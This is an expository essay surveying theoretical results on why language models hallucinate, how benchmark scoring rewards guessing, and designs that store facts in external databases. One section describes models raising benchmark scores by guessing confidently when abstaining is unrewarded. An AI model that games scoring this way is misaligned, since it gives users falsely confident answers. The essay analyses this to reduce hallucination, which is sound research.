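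### Facts that appear only once

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) distinguishes systematic facts from arbitrary ones. A model can learn the rule behind 572 < 120,523 and apply it to numbers it has never seen. Birthdays follow no rule, so a model that has never read a person's birthday can't work it out.

To estimate how often this matters, Kalai and Vempala use the *missing mass*, the share of new statements from a source that the training text doesn't contain. Nobody can observe this directly, but the share of training statements that appear exactly once is an estimate of it. Alan Turing devised this estimate, and I. J. Good published it in 1953.

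Suppose the training text contains 10,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 2,000 of these are the only mention of that person's birthday. If someone removed one statement at random and looked for it among the other 9,999, they would fail to find it 20% of the time. A new statement from the same source is in almost the same position, so the missing mass is about 20%. A model that has fitted this text well will then make errors at about the same rate:

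1. The model produces each kind of statement about as often as the source does. About 20% of the source's statements give birthdays that the training text lacks, so about 20% of the model's output will be birthdays it never read.
2. Nothing in the training text separates the right date for such a person from the 364 wrong ones.
3. Nearly all of that 20% will therefore be false.

Kalai and Vempala call a model *calibrated* if it meets the condition in the first step. This differs from stating one's confidence accurately. A model that answers "I don't know" about every birthday absent from its training data may report its confidence with perfect accuracy, but it is badly calibrated in their sense because its output lacks birthdays that appear in the source. Pretraining pushes models towards this kind of calibration. If the statements to which a model assigns high probability make up 80% of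 the text but only 70% of its output, raising their probability will improve its predictions, so the training algorithm tends to raise it.

In 2025 Kalai and Vempala, with two of Kalai's colleagues at OpenAI, extended the argument to models that answer questions and may say "I don't know". With a probability of at least 99%, the error rate satisfies:

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

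Here *s* is the share of training examples whose question no other example answers, *E* is the number of possible wrong answers (364 for a birthday), *N* is the number of training examples, and δ measures how far the model is from calibrated. If *s* is 0.2 and δ is 0, a model trained on 100 million examples must be wrong at least 18% of the time. With a million examples, the minimum falls to about 8%, and with 10,000 the formula gives a negative number, so it guarantees nothing. The same paper describes a calibrated method whose error rate barely exceeds *s*, so nobody could raise the bound by much.

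The proof turns the model into a classifier that accepts a statement if the model gives it more than a certain probability. The model's error rate when generating text is at least about twice the classifier's error rate on a test with equal numbers of true statements and random errors. If the classifier can only guess, it is wrong half the time, so the model would generate almost nothing but errors.

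The bound is a minimum, and other causes produce more errors. Models have often invented references, even though training text mentions most publications several times, on web pages and in the references of other works. Some errors come from how a model represents text. DeepSeek-V3, which receives words as tokens, answered "2" or "3" when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 spelled the word out and correctly counted one.

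A model can also avoid the bound by being uncalibrated. A program with a database of answers and a calculator could answer the questions those cover, say "I don't know" to the rest, and never hallucinate. The OpenAI paper therefore concludes that hallucinations are inevitable only for models with no training beyond pretraining.

### Saying anything new

Giving up calibration helps only if the model also stops making statements that aren't in its training text. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, say that a model *innovates* if it has any chance of making such a statement. In Kalai and Vempala's framework, every training statement is true, so a model that hallucinates must innovate. Das and Srivastava prove that a model that innovates almost always hallucinates too.

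Suppose the training text lacks a million plausible statements, at most 1,000 of which are true, and gives no reason to think any of them more likely than the others. If the model might produce one of these statements, that statement has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of being true, so the probability that the model sometimes hallucinates is at least 99.9%.

They also prove a bound on the rate. With a probability of at least 1 − *d*,

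false share of output ≥ new share of output × (1 − *K*/(*d* × *U*))

where *U* is the number of unseen statements and *K* is the largest possible number of facts. In the example, *K*/*U* is 0.001. If *d* is 0.05 and 20% of the model's output is new, then at least 19.6% of its output is false, with 95% probability. More training text doesn't weaken this conclusion unless it reduces how much the model innovates.

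The result depends heavily on the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. A model that adds two numbers for the first time is innovating, but it will usually be right if it has learned to add. Das and Srivastava have therefore come close to characterising when models hallucinate about arbitrary facts, but not when they hallucinate in general. Their framework also defines truth only by the source, so a model that produces a true statement the source never mentions counts as hallucinating.

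Their experiment adds little because it measures nonsense more than falsehood. They trained very simple word-prediction models on 2,350 customer reviews and found that the share of new text in the output closely tracked the share that judges rejected. The judges, who were the researchers themselves and four language models, decided only whether each text could be a review.

### What the marking scheme rewards

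Post-training could teach a model to abstain, but developers usually judge the result by tests that score "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer, so a model can raise its score by guessing. Of the ten influential benchmarks examined in the OpenAI paper, nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, marks answers out of 10. Under its instructions, a fair answer that contains hallucinations should get 5 or 6, while an answer that doesn't help the user, which could include "I don't know", should get only 3 or 4.

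A tester can change this by deducting points for errors. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, for some threshold *t*. A model whose answer has a probability *p* of being right can then expect to score:

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

The expected score for answering is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. For a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model that is exactly 75% sure has an expected score of 0.75 − 0.25 × 3 = 0, the same as for abstaining. The table gives the expected score for other cases.

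| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 (*t* = 0.5) | Penalty of 3 (*t* = 0.75) | Penalty of 9 (*t* = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on the use. A wrong guess about what an acronym stands for does less harm than a wrong figure for how many people a lift can carry. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes open rubrics, which state the penalty in the question itself. A model could then limit its guesses to questions where guessing is harmless.

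OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5-mini were given the factual questions of SimpleQA without a stated scoring rubric. o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and only 20.8% wrong, because it declined 63.2% of the questions. A ranking by accuracy would put o4-mini first. When told that errors carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini declined only 1.5% and got 21.8% right, slightly more than o4-mini's 20.2%. GPT-5-mini had evidently been withholding guesses, most of which were wrong.

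In February 2026 Kalai and colleagues also tested four larger models, all of which now have successors. They tried a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice, compares the answers, and says "I don't know" if they disagree. The shares below are calculated from the published scores, so they may be off by a point because of rounding.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right with check | Wrong with check | No answer with check |
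|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% | 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% | 46% |

The check removed at least a third of each model's errors, and about two-thirds for three of the models. It also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would leave it out. Some of the "errors" may be faults in SimpleQA's answer key, but those faults would not explain why the check removed so many errors.

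The marking scheme can't be the whole explanation. Even when the instructions included a penalty of 3 or 9 points, all four models answered so many questions wrongly that their scores were negative, and they would have done better by declining every question. Years of training on the old incentives may have made them overconfident, or they may not be able to judge their own chances well enough. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

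Newer models may be more reliable. Mythos 5.1 had a net score of 0.57 on factual questions, so it got at most 21.5% of them wrong, though those questions may not have been as hard as SimpleQA's.

### The price of rejecting falsehoods

*Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Guo and Li, 2026) proves that a model with limited memory will accept some falsehoods even if it has read every true statement on a subject. In that case the missing mass is zero, and the model only has to recognise those statements and reject all others.

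They consider a large set of plausible statements, such as every combination of a name and a birthday, of which a small and random fraction are facts. The model gives each statement a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be a fact. Let P be the distribution of the scores it gives to facts, and Q the distribution of the scores it gives to non-facts. When non-facts vastly outnumber facts, storing *n* facts takes about

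*n* × KL(P ‖ Q) bits, where KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ<sub>x</sub> P(x) log<sub>2</sub>(P(x)/Q(x))

and *x* runs over the possible scores. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. It is 0 if the model scores facts and non-facts alike, which takes no memory, and it rises as the model separates them more sharply. Guo and Li prove that no method can use less memory than this for given error rates, provided P and Q are the cheapest distributions that achieve those rates, and that some method needs no more.

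In the simplest case, the model accepts every fact and a share *e* of the non-facts. P gives "accept" a probability of 1 and Q gives it a probability of *e*, so the model needs log<sub>2</sub>(1/*e*) bits per fact. That is 6.6 bits if the model accepts 1% of non-facts and 10 bits if it accepts 0.1%. Each extra bit per fact halves *e*.

The logarithm can be explained with a thought experiment in which a trainer searches an endless list of random rules, each of which accepts 1% of all statements. A rule accepts any one fact with probability 1/100 and all *n* facts with probability 1/100<sup>*n*</sup>, so the trainer would have to search about 100<sup>*n*</sup> rules to find one that accepts every fact. The model then needs to store only that rule's position in the list, which takes *n* × log<sub>2</sub> 100 bits, or about 6.6 bits per fact. But the rule also accepts 1% of the non-facts, which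 the model cannot tell apart from the facts.

A model that accepts only 1% of plausible falsehoods can still accept more falsehoods than truths, because there are many more ways to be wrong than right. If there are 1,000 plausible falsehoods for every fact, the model accepts ten falsehoods for every fact.

A model can accept fewer non-facts if it also rejects some facts, which amounts to saying "I don't know" about things it has read. By Guo and Li's formula, with the same 6.6 bits per fact, a model that accepts only 90% of the facts can cut its acceptance of non-facts from 1% to about 0.4%. If it accepts only half of the facts, it can cut that rate to 0.0025%. Abstaining therefore reduces errors, but the model also declines some questions it could have answered.

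Guo and Li also conclude that a model can't avoid every falsehood without unlimited memory, unless it rejects everything. This holds only in the limit, as the number of non-facts per fact grows without end. For a finite set, the model could store a list of all the facts. An efficiently coded list takes about 11.4 bits per fact with 1,000 non-facts per fact, and about 21.4 with a million. Finite memory is therefore enough to eliminate every error in these cases, but training aims for a low average loss, and eliminating the last few errors takes a lot of memory for a small improvement.

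Guo and Li prove that, under the logarithmic loss common in training, a model short of memory does best by giving every fact the same high score, most non-facts 0, and the remaining non-facts the same high score as the facts. For example, every fact and 1% of the non-facts might get 0.9. Doubtful statements therefore don't get middling scores that would let a cautious user filter them out. In this example, a threshold below 0.9 lets all the high-scoring falsehoods through, and a higher one rejects every fact.

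Guo and Li tested this on small networks trained from scratch to recognise 15,145 random strings of 15 letters. Some non-facts did get scores as high as the facts, though the scores were more spread out than the theory predicts. The error rates of the network with one parameter per fact were within about 12% of the theoretical minimum. When the researchers gave more weight to recognising facts, the networks missed fewer facts but accepted far more non-facts.

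They then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B, a small language model, to recognise 10,000 random 13-digit numbers or 10,000 real ISBNs, the numbers that identify books. All 12 runs came within 14% to 22% of the minimum. Pretraining made learning faster but did not noticeably improve the final trade-off. In both experiments, models judged strings supplied to them, and the proof averages over non-facts chosen at random. The falsehoods a model accepts may come up more or less often than these averages suggest when the model writes its own answers or a user asks mostly about famous people.

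Large models may not be short of memory. The networks trained from scratch stored about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, a billion arbitrary facts with a 0.1% error rate would need about 5 billion parameters, which many models have. Guo and Li reply that language and reasoning take up the same parameters and improve predictions more than isolated facts do, so training leaves less room for those facts. The fine-tuned model used only 0.17 to 0.27 bits of memory per trainable parameter. Storing the facts outside the network would remove this limit.

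### Knowing when to give up on a proof

No program, however much memory it has, can correctly sort every sentence of arithmetic into true and false, so a system that must answer yes or no to each will get some of them wrong. In *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability*, Imamura (2026) asks what happens if the system may also abstain.

Take a consistent formal theory with enough arithmetic to describe computer programs. Some sentences are *provable* from its axioms, and some are *refutable*, which means that their negations are provable. By Gödel's theorem, others are neither. It seems reasonable to ask for a program that says "yes" to every provable sentence, "no" to every refutable one, and "I don't know" when it can't tell. Imamura shows that no program can do this if it always finishes:

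1. Suppose such a program exists, and let S be the set of sentences to which it says "yes".
2. S contains every provable sentence and no refutable one, so it separates the two kinds.
3. Anyone can find out whether a sentence is in S by running the program and waiting for its answer, so S is computable.
4. Logicians have proved that for such a theory no computable set separates the provable sentences from the refutable ones. The program therefore can't exist.

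The fourth step uses a sentence closely related to the liar sentence. For any program of this kind, one can write a sentence G that amounts to "The program does not output 'yes' for G." If the program outputs "yes", the theory can prove that it did by checking the calculation step by step, so G is refutable and the program should have output "no". If the program outputs "no" or abstains with "I don't know", the theory can prove that it didn't output "yes", so G is provable and the program should have output "yes".

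The argument depends on the program always finishing. A program could instead search through all possible proofs until it found one of the sentence or of its negation. It would make no errors and would eventually answer every provable or refutable question. On any other sentence it would run forever, because checking finitely many proofs can't rule out a later one that settles the question. For the provable and refutable sentences of a theory, then, the difficult part is deciding when to stop and say "I don't know". Imamura proves that for some harder pairs of sets, even a program that may run forever can't cover both sets without error.

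Other parts of mathematics have no such limit. Presburger arithmetic, which has addition but no multiplication, is *decidable*, meaning that an algorithm can determine whether any sentence in it is true. So is the standard theory of the real numbers with addition and multiplication. A system that used the right algorithm could answer every question in these theories correctly. As Imamura points out, this does not show that a given language model would do so.

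### Errors on infinitely many questions

A similar argument has led some writers to conclude that language models will always hallucinate. In 2024 Ziwei Xu and colleagues proved that in certain imaginary worlds every language model gives wrong answers to infinitely many questions. They number all possible programs, then choose the "correct" answers so that each program keeps disagreeing with them. Suzuki, He and colleagues accept the theorem and prove a stronger version in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025), but they deny that it explains the errors people see in practice.

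An infinite set of questions can have a very small total probability of being asked. Suppose people ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that answers the first twenty questions correctly and fails on all the rest fails on infinitely many questions, but users will see an error only about once in a million questions. Engineers accept something similar in data compression, where a scheme may fail on a large set of messages that hardly ever occur.

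Suzuki and colleagues then prove that a suitable training method can make the probability of an error arbitrarily small, whatever the correct answers are and however often people ask each question. Their method stores every question in the training data with its answer, repeats that answer when the same question comes up, and otherwise returns a blank. There are only finitely many short questions, so with enough data the method will have stored nearly all of them, and very long questions are rare.

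The proof depends on strict conditions. The training answers must be correct, and the training questions must come from the same source as the later ones. The proof also requires more training examples than there are possible strings, and with 26 letters and a space, there are about 4 × 10<sup>28</sup> strings of just 20 characters. Suzuki and colleagues use the method for the proof and do not recommend it for practice. They also prove that, without further assumptions, no other method can work with much less data in the worst case. Real language has patterns that a model can exploit, but the proof does not use them, so that its conclusion stays general.

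Their result fits well with Kalai and Vempala's. The memoriser fails on questions that were missing from its training data, so its error rate is the missing mass. If a fifth of the training questions appear only once, it will fail on about a fifth of new questions. Its error rate becomes negligible only when the share of training questions that appear once is negligible too. The proof counts a blank as an error unless a blank is an acceptable answer. If "I don't know" were always acceptable, the memoriser could say that whenever a question was missing from its training data, and it would never be wrong, however little data it had.

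Bowen Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, objects that the future need not resemble the training data. Developers can correct a model's errors about its training data, but they can't guarantee that it will generalise correctly to new situations. Xu agrees that a model could avoid many errors by saying "I don't know", but thinks this would sacrifice too many useful answers. Somebody who tells a system that 1 + 1 = 2 and that *x* × 2 = *x* + *x* does not want to hear "I don't know" when they ask for 1 × 2. A second model that checks the first one's answers would also have to generalise, so it could be wrong too.

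This objection rules out any guarantee that errors will stay negligible in every future situation. It doesn't show that errors will be common, because a model without such a guarantee can still generalise correctly nearly every time.

### Which errors are unavoidable?

The proofs concern different obstacles, and a developer can get round each of them in a different way.

| Result | It assumes that | It stops applying if |
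|---|---|---|
| Missing mass (Kalai and Vempala) | The model produces statements about as often as its source does, and has no clue to which unseen ones are true | The model declines to state arbitrary facts it hasn't read |
| Innovation (Das and Srivastava) | Unseen statements are rarely true, and all equally likely to be | The model only repeats its training text, or has learned a rule that covers the new case |
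| Memory (Guo and Li) | Facts are random and rare among plausible statements, and memory is limited | The model has enough memory to list the facts, or rejects everything |
| Undecidability (Imamura) | The program always finishes, and the theory includes enough arithmetic | The program may decline some provable or refutable sentences, or the theory is decidable |
| Negligible error (Suzuki and colleagues) | Training answers are correct, plentiful and from the same source as later questions | The questions change or the data run short |

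The negative results show that under certain conditions a model must make some errors or leave some questions unanswered, but none of them shows that a model had to make a particular error. The OpenAI paper reports that DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates for Adam Kalai's birthday in three attempts, although the prompt asked it to answer only if it knew. The model could have said that it didn't know, or its developers could have put the date in the training text.

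The other limits also don't make any particular error unavoidable. A model with 6.6 bits per fact must accept about 1% of non-facts if it accepts every fact, but a developer who notices one of these falsehoods can use a little more memory to reject it. For any single provable or refutable sentence of arithmetic, either a program that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" gives the right answer. Imamura's theorem rules out only a program that answers correctly for all such sentences.

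Some gaps in a model's knowledge are unavoidable. If a stranger's birthday appears in nothing the model can access, better training won't raise its chance of guessing correctly much above 1 in 365. But the model can still say "I don't know" instead of guessing.

In less extreme cases, whether a model should abstain depends on how heavily errors are penalised. When Gemini 3 Pro compared two of its own answers to decide whether to abstain, its errors on SimpleQA fell from 28% to 9% and its right answers from 71% to 61%. This check lowers its score from 0.71 to 0.61 if errors carry no penalty, but raises it from about −0.13 to 0.34 if each error loses 3 points.

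## What changes when facts are stored outside the network?

If a stranger's birthday is on record somewhere, a model can look it up instead of guessing. It could also have learned the date in training, but parameters are a poor place to keep records. Arbitrary facts take up a lot of memory, nobody can point to where in the network a fact is stored or say which text it came from, and it is hard to change one fact without disturbing others.

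### Editing a fact in the parameters

ROME, a well-known editing method, changes a single layer of the network. In that layer, the network multiplies the activations for the fact's subject, *k*, by a parameter matrix, *W*. ROME finds an output, *v*\*, that would make the model give the new answer, then makes the smallest change to *W* for which *Wk* = *v*\*.

He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, used ROME to edit facts in GPT-J, an old model with 6 billion parameters. In one example, the edit was meant to make the model name the Eiffel Tower as the tallest building in the world. They checked whether the model recalled the new fact, retained a related one, and could combine the two.

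| Question | Right answer after the edit | Accuracy over 240 such cases |
|---|---|---|
| Which building is the tallest in the world? | The Eiffel Tower | 92.5% |
| Which country is the Eiffel Tower in? | France | 90.8% |
| Which country is the tallest building in the world in? | France | 28.3% |

If the model could reliably combine the two facts, it would get the last question right about 84% of the time.

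Edits to the second fact in the chain carried over even less well to two-step questions. If an edit moves the Burj Khalifa to Spain, the model should also place the tallest building in the world in Spain. After edits of this kind, the model recalled the new fact 79.7% of the time but answered only 3.9% of the two-step questions correctly. He and colleagues attribute this partly to the order of the layers. The model may identify the tallest building only after the calculation has passed the layer that holds the new location, and it can't return to that layer. Writing out the intermediate step would have given the model another pass through the layers, but the prompt encouraged it to answer directly.

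The researchers also inserted copies of each fact into six layers. Average accuracy on two-step questions rose from 16.1% to 31.6%. But in a separate test, the share of neighbouring facts that remained intact after an edit fell from 76.3% to 17.0%.

Other editing methods have similar trouble. When an athlete changes teams, facts that depend on the team should change, while the athlete's nationality should not. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested five methods on GPT-J. On average, the methods updated 62.5% of the facts that should have changed and corrupted 64.7% of those that should have stayed the same.

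Slocum and colleagues trained a network on invented documents. This training carries over to related questions much better, but the network still has no entry that someone could inspect or delete.

### Fetching documents at answer time

The simplest alternative, *retrieval-augmented generation*, leaves the model unchanged. A program searches a collection of documents for passages related to the question and adds them to the prompt. *Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested a basic version with SmolLM2, an open model with only 360 million parameters. For each question, a keyword search picked four 100-word passages from Wikipedia. The model's accuracy on SimpleQA Verified rose from 1.4% to 17.9%.

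A user can read the passages, and an operator can update the collection without retraining the model. The model can also use the updated facts to answer questions that need several steps. *Co-Evolving Structured Knowledge and Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) replaced facts in a structured knowledge base with invented ones. Without retraining, its system answered multi-step questions about the new facts much better than the rival system Search-R1.

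A retrieved passage can give a model updated facts, but the model's parameters still contain the old ones, and the model may rely on them instead of the passage. *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues, 2025) also observes that small models often make poor use of retrieved passages and that irrelevant text can distract them.

### A bank of stated beliefs

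An early proposal, *Enriching a Model's Notion of Belief using a Persistent Memory* (2021), stored the model's own answers in a "BeliefBank", a list of statements, each with a label of true or false and a strength between 0 and 1. For example, it might list "a poodle is a dog" as true with a strength of 0.9. Constraints such as "if a poodle is a dog, it is an animal" link the statements.

Suppose the model also answers, with a strength of 0.6, that a poodle is not an animal, and the rule has a strength of 1 (both figures are invented). The two answers and the rule contradict one another. A solver, which is a program that looks for the cheapest way to remove contradictions, has three options:

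- Break the rule, at a cost of 1.
- Deny that a poodle is a dog, at a cost of 0.9.
- Accept that a poodle is an animal, at a cost of 0.6.

The solver chooses the revision with the lowest total penalty and corrects the stored beliefs. The system can also add relevant beliefs to the prompt, such as "a poodle is a dog", and ask the model again. In the paper's illustration, this corrected two of the model's four mistakes, and the solver then corrected another.

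The later version of the paper, *BeliefBank* (2021), describes the goal as "a systematic notion of belief". The bank makes the system's answers more coherent, which was one of Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria for belief. Anyone can also read the bank's entries, but they came from the model and have no cited source. If the model is confident about several related falsehoods, the solver may flip a true answer that conflicts with them.

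### Training a model to look facts up

Zhao and colleagues tried to keep specific facts out of the parameters from the start. Their models learn general knowledge in the usual way, such as that people have mothers and birthdays, but look up the names and dates. Later work calls these *limited memory language models*. The method has four steps:

1. *Extract the facts.* GPT-4o marked up 1,000 documents, and the researchers used these to train a smaller model that marked up the rest of a Wikipedia corpus. Each fact has the form (subject, relation) → object, such as (Napoleon, birth date) → August 15th, 1769. The database held 54.6 million of them.
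2. *Insert lookup calls into the text.* After "Napoleon was born on", the training text now contains a query for Napoleon's birth date and the value that the database returns. The original sentence then continues with the date.
3. *Leave the returned values out of the training loss.* The model gets no penalty for failing to predict them.
4. *Query the database when generating.* The model writes a query, and a program finds the closest match in the database and inserts its value. The model then carries on writing.

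The loss in the third step is the usual one with some terms missing:

L = −Σ<sub>t ∉ M</sub> log P(x<sub>t</sub> | x<sub>1</sub>, …, x<sub>t−1</sub>)

Here x<sub>t</sub> is the token at position *t*, and M is the set of positions that the returned values occupy. The model still has to predict the date in the original sentence, but the same date is already in the text just before it. Copying the date is easier than memorising it, so training does little to make the model store it.

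Zhao and colleagues tested the effect of storing facts outside the network by having models write short biographies. A model with 382 million parameters that looked up facts in a database got 31.9% of its claims right, compared with 14.0% for a model trained on the same text without lookups. The first model's score fell to 12.8% when the database was switched off. Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, scored 34.0%.

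An organisation that already has a knowledge base may not need to extract one. For such organisations, *KARLA* (2026) generates the training examples from the existing base.

### Queries taken from the activations

Many facts don't fit the (subject, relation) → object form, and a written query can miss an entry that words the relation differently. Feldman and colleagues therefore removed the triples and the written queries. Their database stores short pieces of text copied from documents, each with a link to its source. Each piece has a *key*, a list of numbers taken from the model's activations at the point where that text occurs.

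When the model needs a fact, it outputs a marker. A program reads the activations at the marker and uses them as the query. It finds the closest of 240 million keys and inserts the matching text. If no key meets the similarity threshold of 0.7, the model continues without inserted text.

For this to work, the activations at a marker must reflect what the model needs to find out. The researchers therefore paired each fact in the training text with a question that it answers, and trained the model to increase this quantity:

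e<sup>*f* · *q* / τ</sup> / Σ<sub>k</sub> e<sup>*f* · *q*<sub>k</sub> / τ</sup>

Here *f* is the query at the marker, *q* represents the matching question, the *q*<sub>k</sub> represent all the questions in the same training batch, and τ is a constant. The fraction approaches 1 when the query resembles the matching question much more than it resembles the others.

The table compares this design with ordinary training, using models with 360 million parameters. TriviaQA covers general trivia, PopQA covers obscure subjects, and in T-REx the model completes a factual sentence.

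| Setup | TriviaQA | PopQA | SimpleQA Verified | T-REx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 18.6% | 18.9% | 1.3% | 50.5% |
| Ordinary model with retrieved documents | 42.5% | 33.9% | 15.3% | 86.4% |
| Co-LMLM | 36.9% | 50.6% | 21.7% | 54.5% |
| Co-LMLM with its database off | 9.2% | 17.3% | 0.5% | 33.3% |
| Co-LMLM with retrieved documents | 48.8% | 51.8% | 27.8% | 86.5% |

The database helped most with obscure subjects, while retrieved documents did better than the database on trivia and much better on completing sentences. Co-LMLM averaged 55.1% on tests of general language understanding, about the same as the ordinary model's 55.0%. When trained only on Wikipedia, Co-LMLM scored 21.2% on SimpleQA Verified, compared with 5.6% for the earlier design, which used triples.

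Feldman and colleagues point out that Co-LMLM scores higher on SimpleQA Verified than Claude Sonnet 4.5. The comparison is uneven because Claude had to answer from memory, without the database that Co-LMLM had.

### One question, before and after deletion

Feldman and colleagues give the example question "Who is the author of *Smoke*?" The model outputs a marker before it starts its answer. The program compares the activations at the marker with the stored keys and returns "Lisa Unger". The model begins its sentence with that name, looks up a description of her, and writes that Lisa Unger, a contemporary fiction author, is the author of *Smoke*. Someone who doubts the answer can open the entry and follow the link to the document it came from. If the entry is wrong, they can correct it.

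Suppose an operator deletes the entry. The same query would then go to the closest remaining key. If that key belongs to another mention of the same fact, the model would still answer "Lisa Unger", so the operator has to find every copy. If it belongs to a different book called *Smoke*, the model might name the wrong author. If no key is similar enough, the model would answer from its parameters. These hold few such facts, and deleting the entry doesn't teach the model to say "I don't know", so it might well make up a name.

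Feldman and colleagues also tested deletion on a larger scale, with 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. They deleted the database entries for 5% of this material and compared the model with one that had never had that material. A statistical test found no significant difference in how the two models handled the deleted facts, and performance on other questions did not drop. A method that retrained the model to forget did more damage to what it was supposed to keep. This doesn't prove that nothing remains after deletion, but the operator can at least confirm that the entries are gone.

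Nozick's condition also becomes easier to test, because researchers can change an entry and ask again instead of training a model on altered text. But this shows only that the answer changes with the database, which may be out of date.

### Lookup tables inside the network

Some recent models have a lookup table built into the network. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes one such design, Engram, developed at the Chinese company DeepSeek and Peking University. In Engram, the last two or three tokens determine which rows of a large table the network reads. After "Princess of Wales", for example, it retrieves numbers that it learned for that phrase. A gate value between 0 and 1, which depends on the rest of the text, controls how much these numbers affect the calculation. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model with 196 billion parameters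 in tables of this kind.

These tables store much of the model's factual knowledge. When Cheng and colleagues switched Engram off, the model kept only 29% to 44% of its performance on factual tests but 81% to 93% on reading comprehension. The figures may overstate the table's role, because the model was never trained to work without it.

Each row in a table like this belongs to a short run of words and contains numbers that people can't read, so the table still isn't a list of facts. Someone who edits the row for "of Alex" to change Alex's employer may also change many other facts about Alex, and a question with different wording may use rows that weren't edited.

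*EngramEdit* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026) avoids much of this. The method generates several wordings of a fact, works out what the table must supply for the model to give the new answer, then solves for the changes to all the rows at once. It penalises changes to rows that the model often uses for other text. After 2,000 edits to LongCat-Flash-Lite, a model with a similar table, the model gave the new facts in 99.5% of tests with the original wording and 97.0% with new wording. Accuracy on unrelated facts fell only from 86.8% to 85.2%. When it wrote out its reasoning, the edited model answered multi-step questions nearly three times as accurately as models edited by the best rival method.

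This is much better than the results for GPT-J, so some networks are harder to edit than others. But an operator still can't read the table to find out what it stores about Alex, and its rows don't include sources.

### What a readable database doesn't fix

A readable database could serve as a "knowledge bank", and it is the closest thing so far to the list of a speaker's beliefs that Icard and colleagues' program needs. But the list is incomplete, because some facts, or at least good guesses, remained in Co-LMLM's parameters. It could still complete a third of the T-REx sentences with its database turned off.

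The database can also be wrong. If the corpus contains a spoof list of capitals, the extraction program will copy the false claims into the database along with the true ones. The link to the source helps catch these errors only if someone checks it.

Extracting facts also introduces errors. Feldman and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 check 790 of the annotations behind their training data and database, and examined some documents by hand. Of these annotations, 89.1% marked a real fact that the extraction program hadn't already marked, but only 76.1% were right in every detail. For example, in an article on a town in Maryland, the program paired a piece of text with the question of when a schoolhouse was built, but the text didn't answer it. The program missed only 19 of 723 facts.

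Triples also exclude a lot. The format can hold (Platypus, class) → mammal, but not "most mammals don't lay eggs" or an explanation of why a battle was lost. Co-LMLM can store any short piece of text, but a piece cut out of a document may lose the conditions the document attached to it.

The model also has to ask for the right thing. Feldman and colleagues examined 100 of Co-LMLM's answers about obscure subjects and found 45 errors:

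| What went wrong | Errors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The lookup returned the wrong text | 32 | Asked who wrote *Rage*, it returned Bob Woodward, who wrote a different book with that title |
| The model never looked up the fact it needed | 12 | Asked for a film's screenwriter, it looked up the year, genre and director |
| The model had the right text but didn't use it | 1 | None given |

The model therefore rarely misused a correct entry, but it had been trained from the start to copy what it retrieved. Forcing it to look something up before every answer corrected 101 wrong answers across the full test and made 63 right answers wrong.

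### Does passing a claim through a tool justify it?

Software that lets a model use tools often records whatever a tool returns as an observation. *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* argues that this can make a guess look like evidence:

1. The justification for a claim consists of the observations behind it and the rules of inference that lead from them to the claim.
2. A step strengthens the justification only if it adds a new observation or a rule that someone has independently shown to be correct.
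3. Sending a claim through a tool doesn't do either of these by itself.

In the paper's example, a model calls a "risk expert" tool to assess a task. The tool passes the request to a second language model, which writes "High risk". The software records this as an observation, even though nobody has observed anything about the task. According to the paper, a better model inside the tool wouldn't help, because it would still add no observation.

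A tool that observes the world is a useful test of this argument. Suppose the drone's system guesses that its path is clear and then takes a laser reading. The reading would be different if there were a wall ahead, so it adds evidence that the guess lacked. This is consistent with the paper, which counts the results of sensors and database queries as observations and excludes only model-generated text.

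Databases are harder to classify than the paper allows, because what matters is how an entry got into the database, and the type of tool doesn't settle that. A railway could keep one database that sensors on the track update and another that holds last year's timetable. Both accept queries, but only the first would show that a train is late. A query to the BeliefBank returns text the model generated earlier, so by the paper's reasoning it should count as generated text. Co-LMLM's database returns words from a web page or an encyclopedia, which are only as reliable as the author's sources.

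The paper also seems too strict about generated text. People trust a laser scanner because its readings have matched measured distances in tests, and they could test a model's risk assessments in the same way. If 95% of its "high risk" verdicts were right, a new one would be good evidence of high risk, and on Goldman's account a belief based on it could be justified. Even a model's agreement with itself can be informative, as when Gemini 3 Pro compared two of its own answers to decide whether to abstain.

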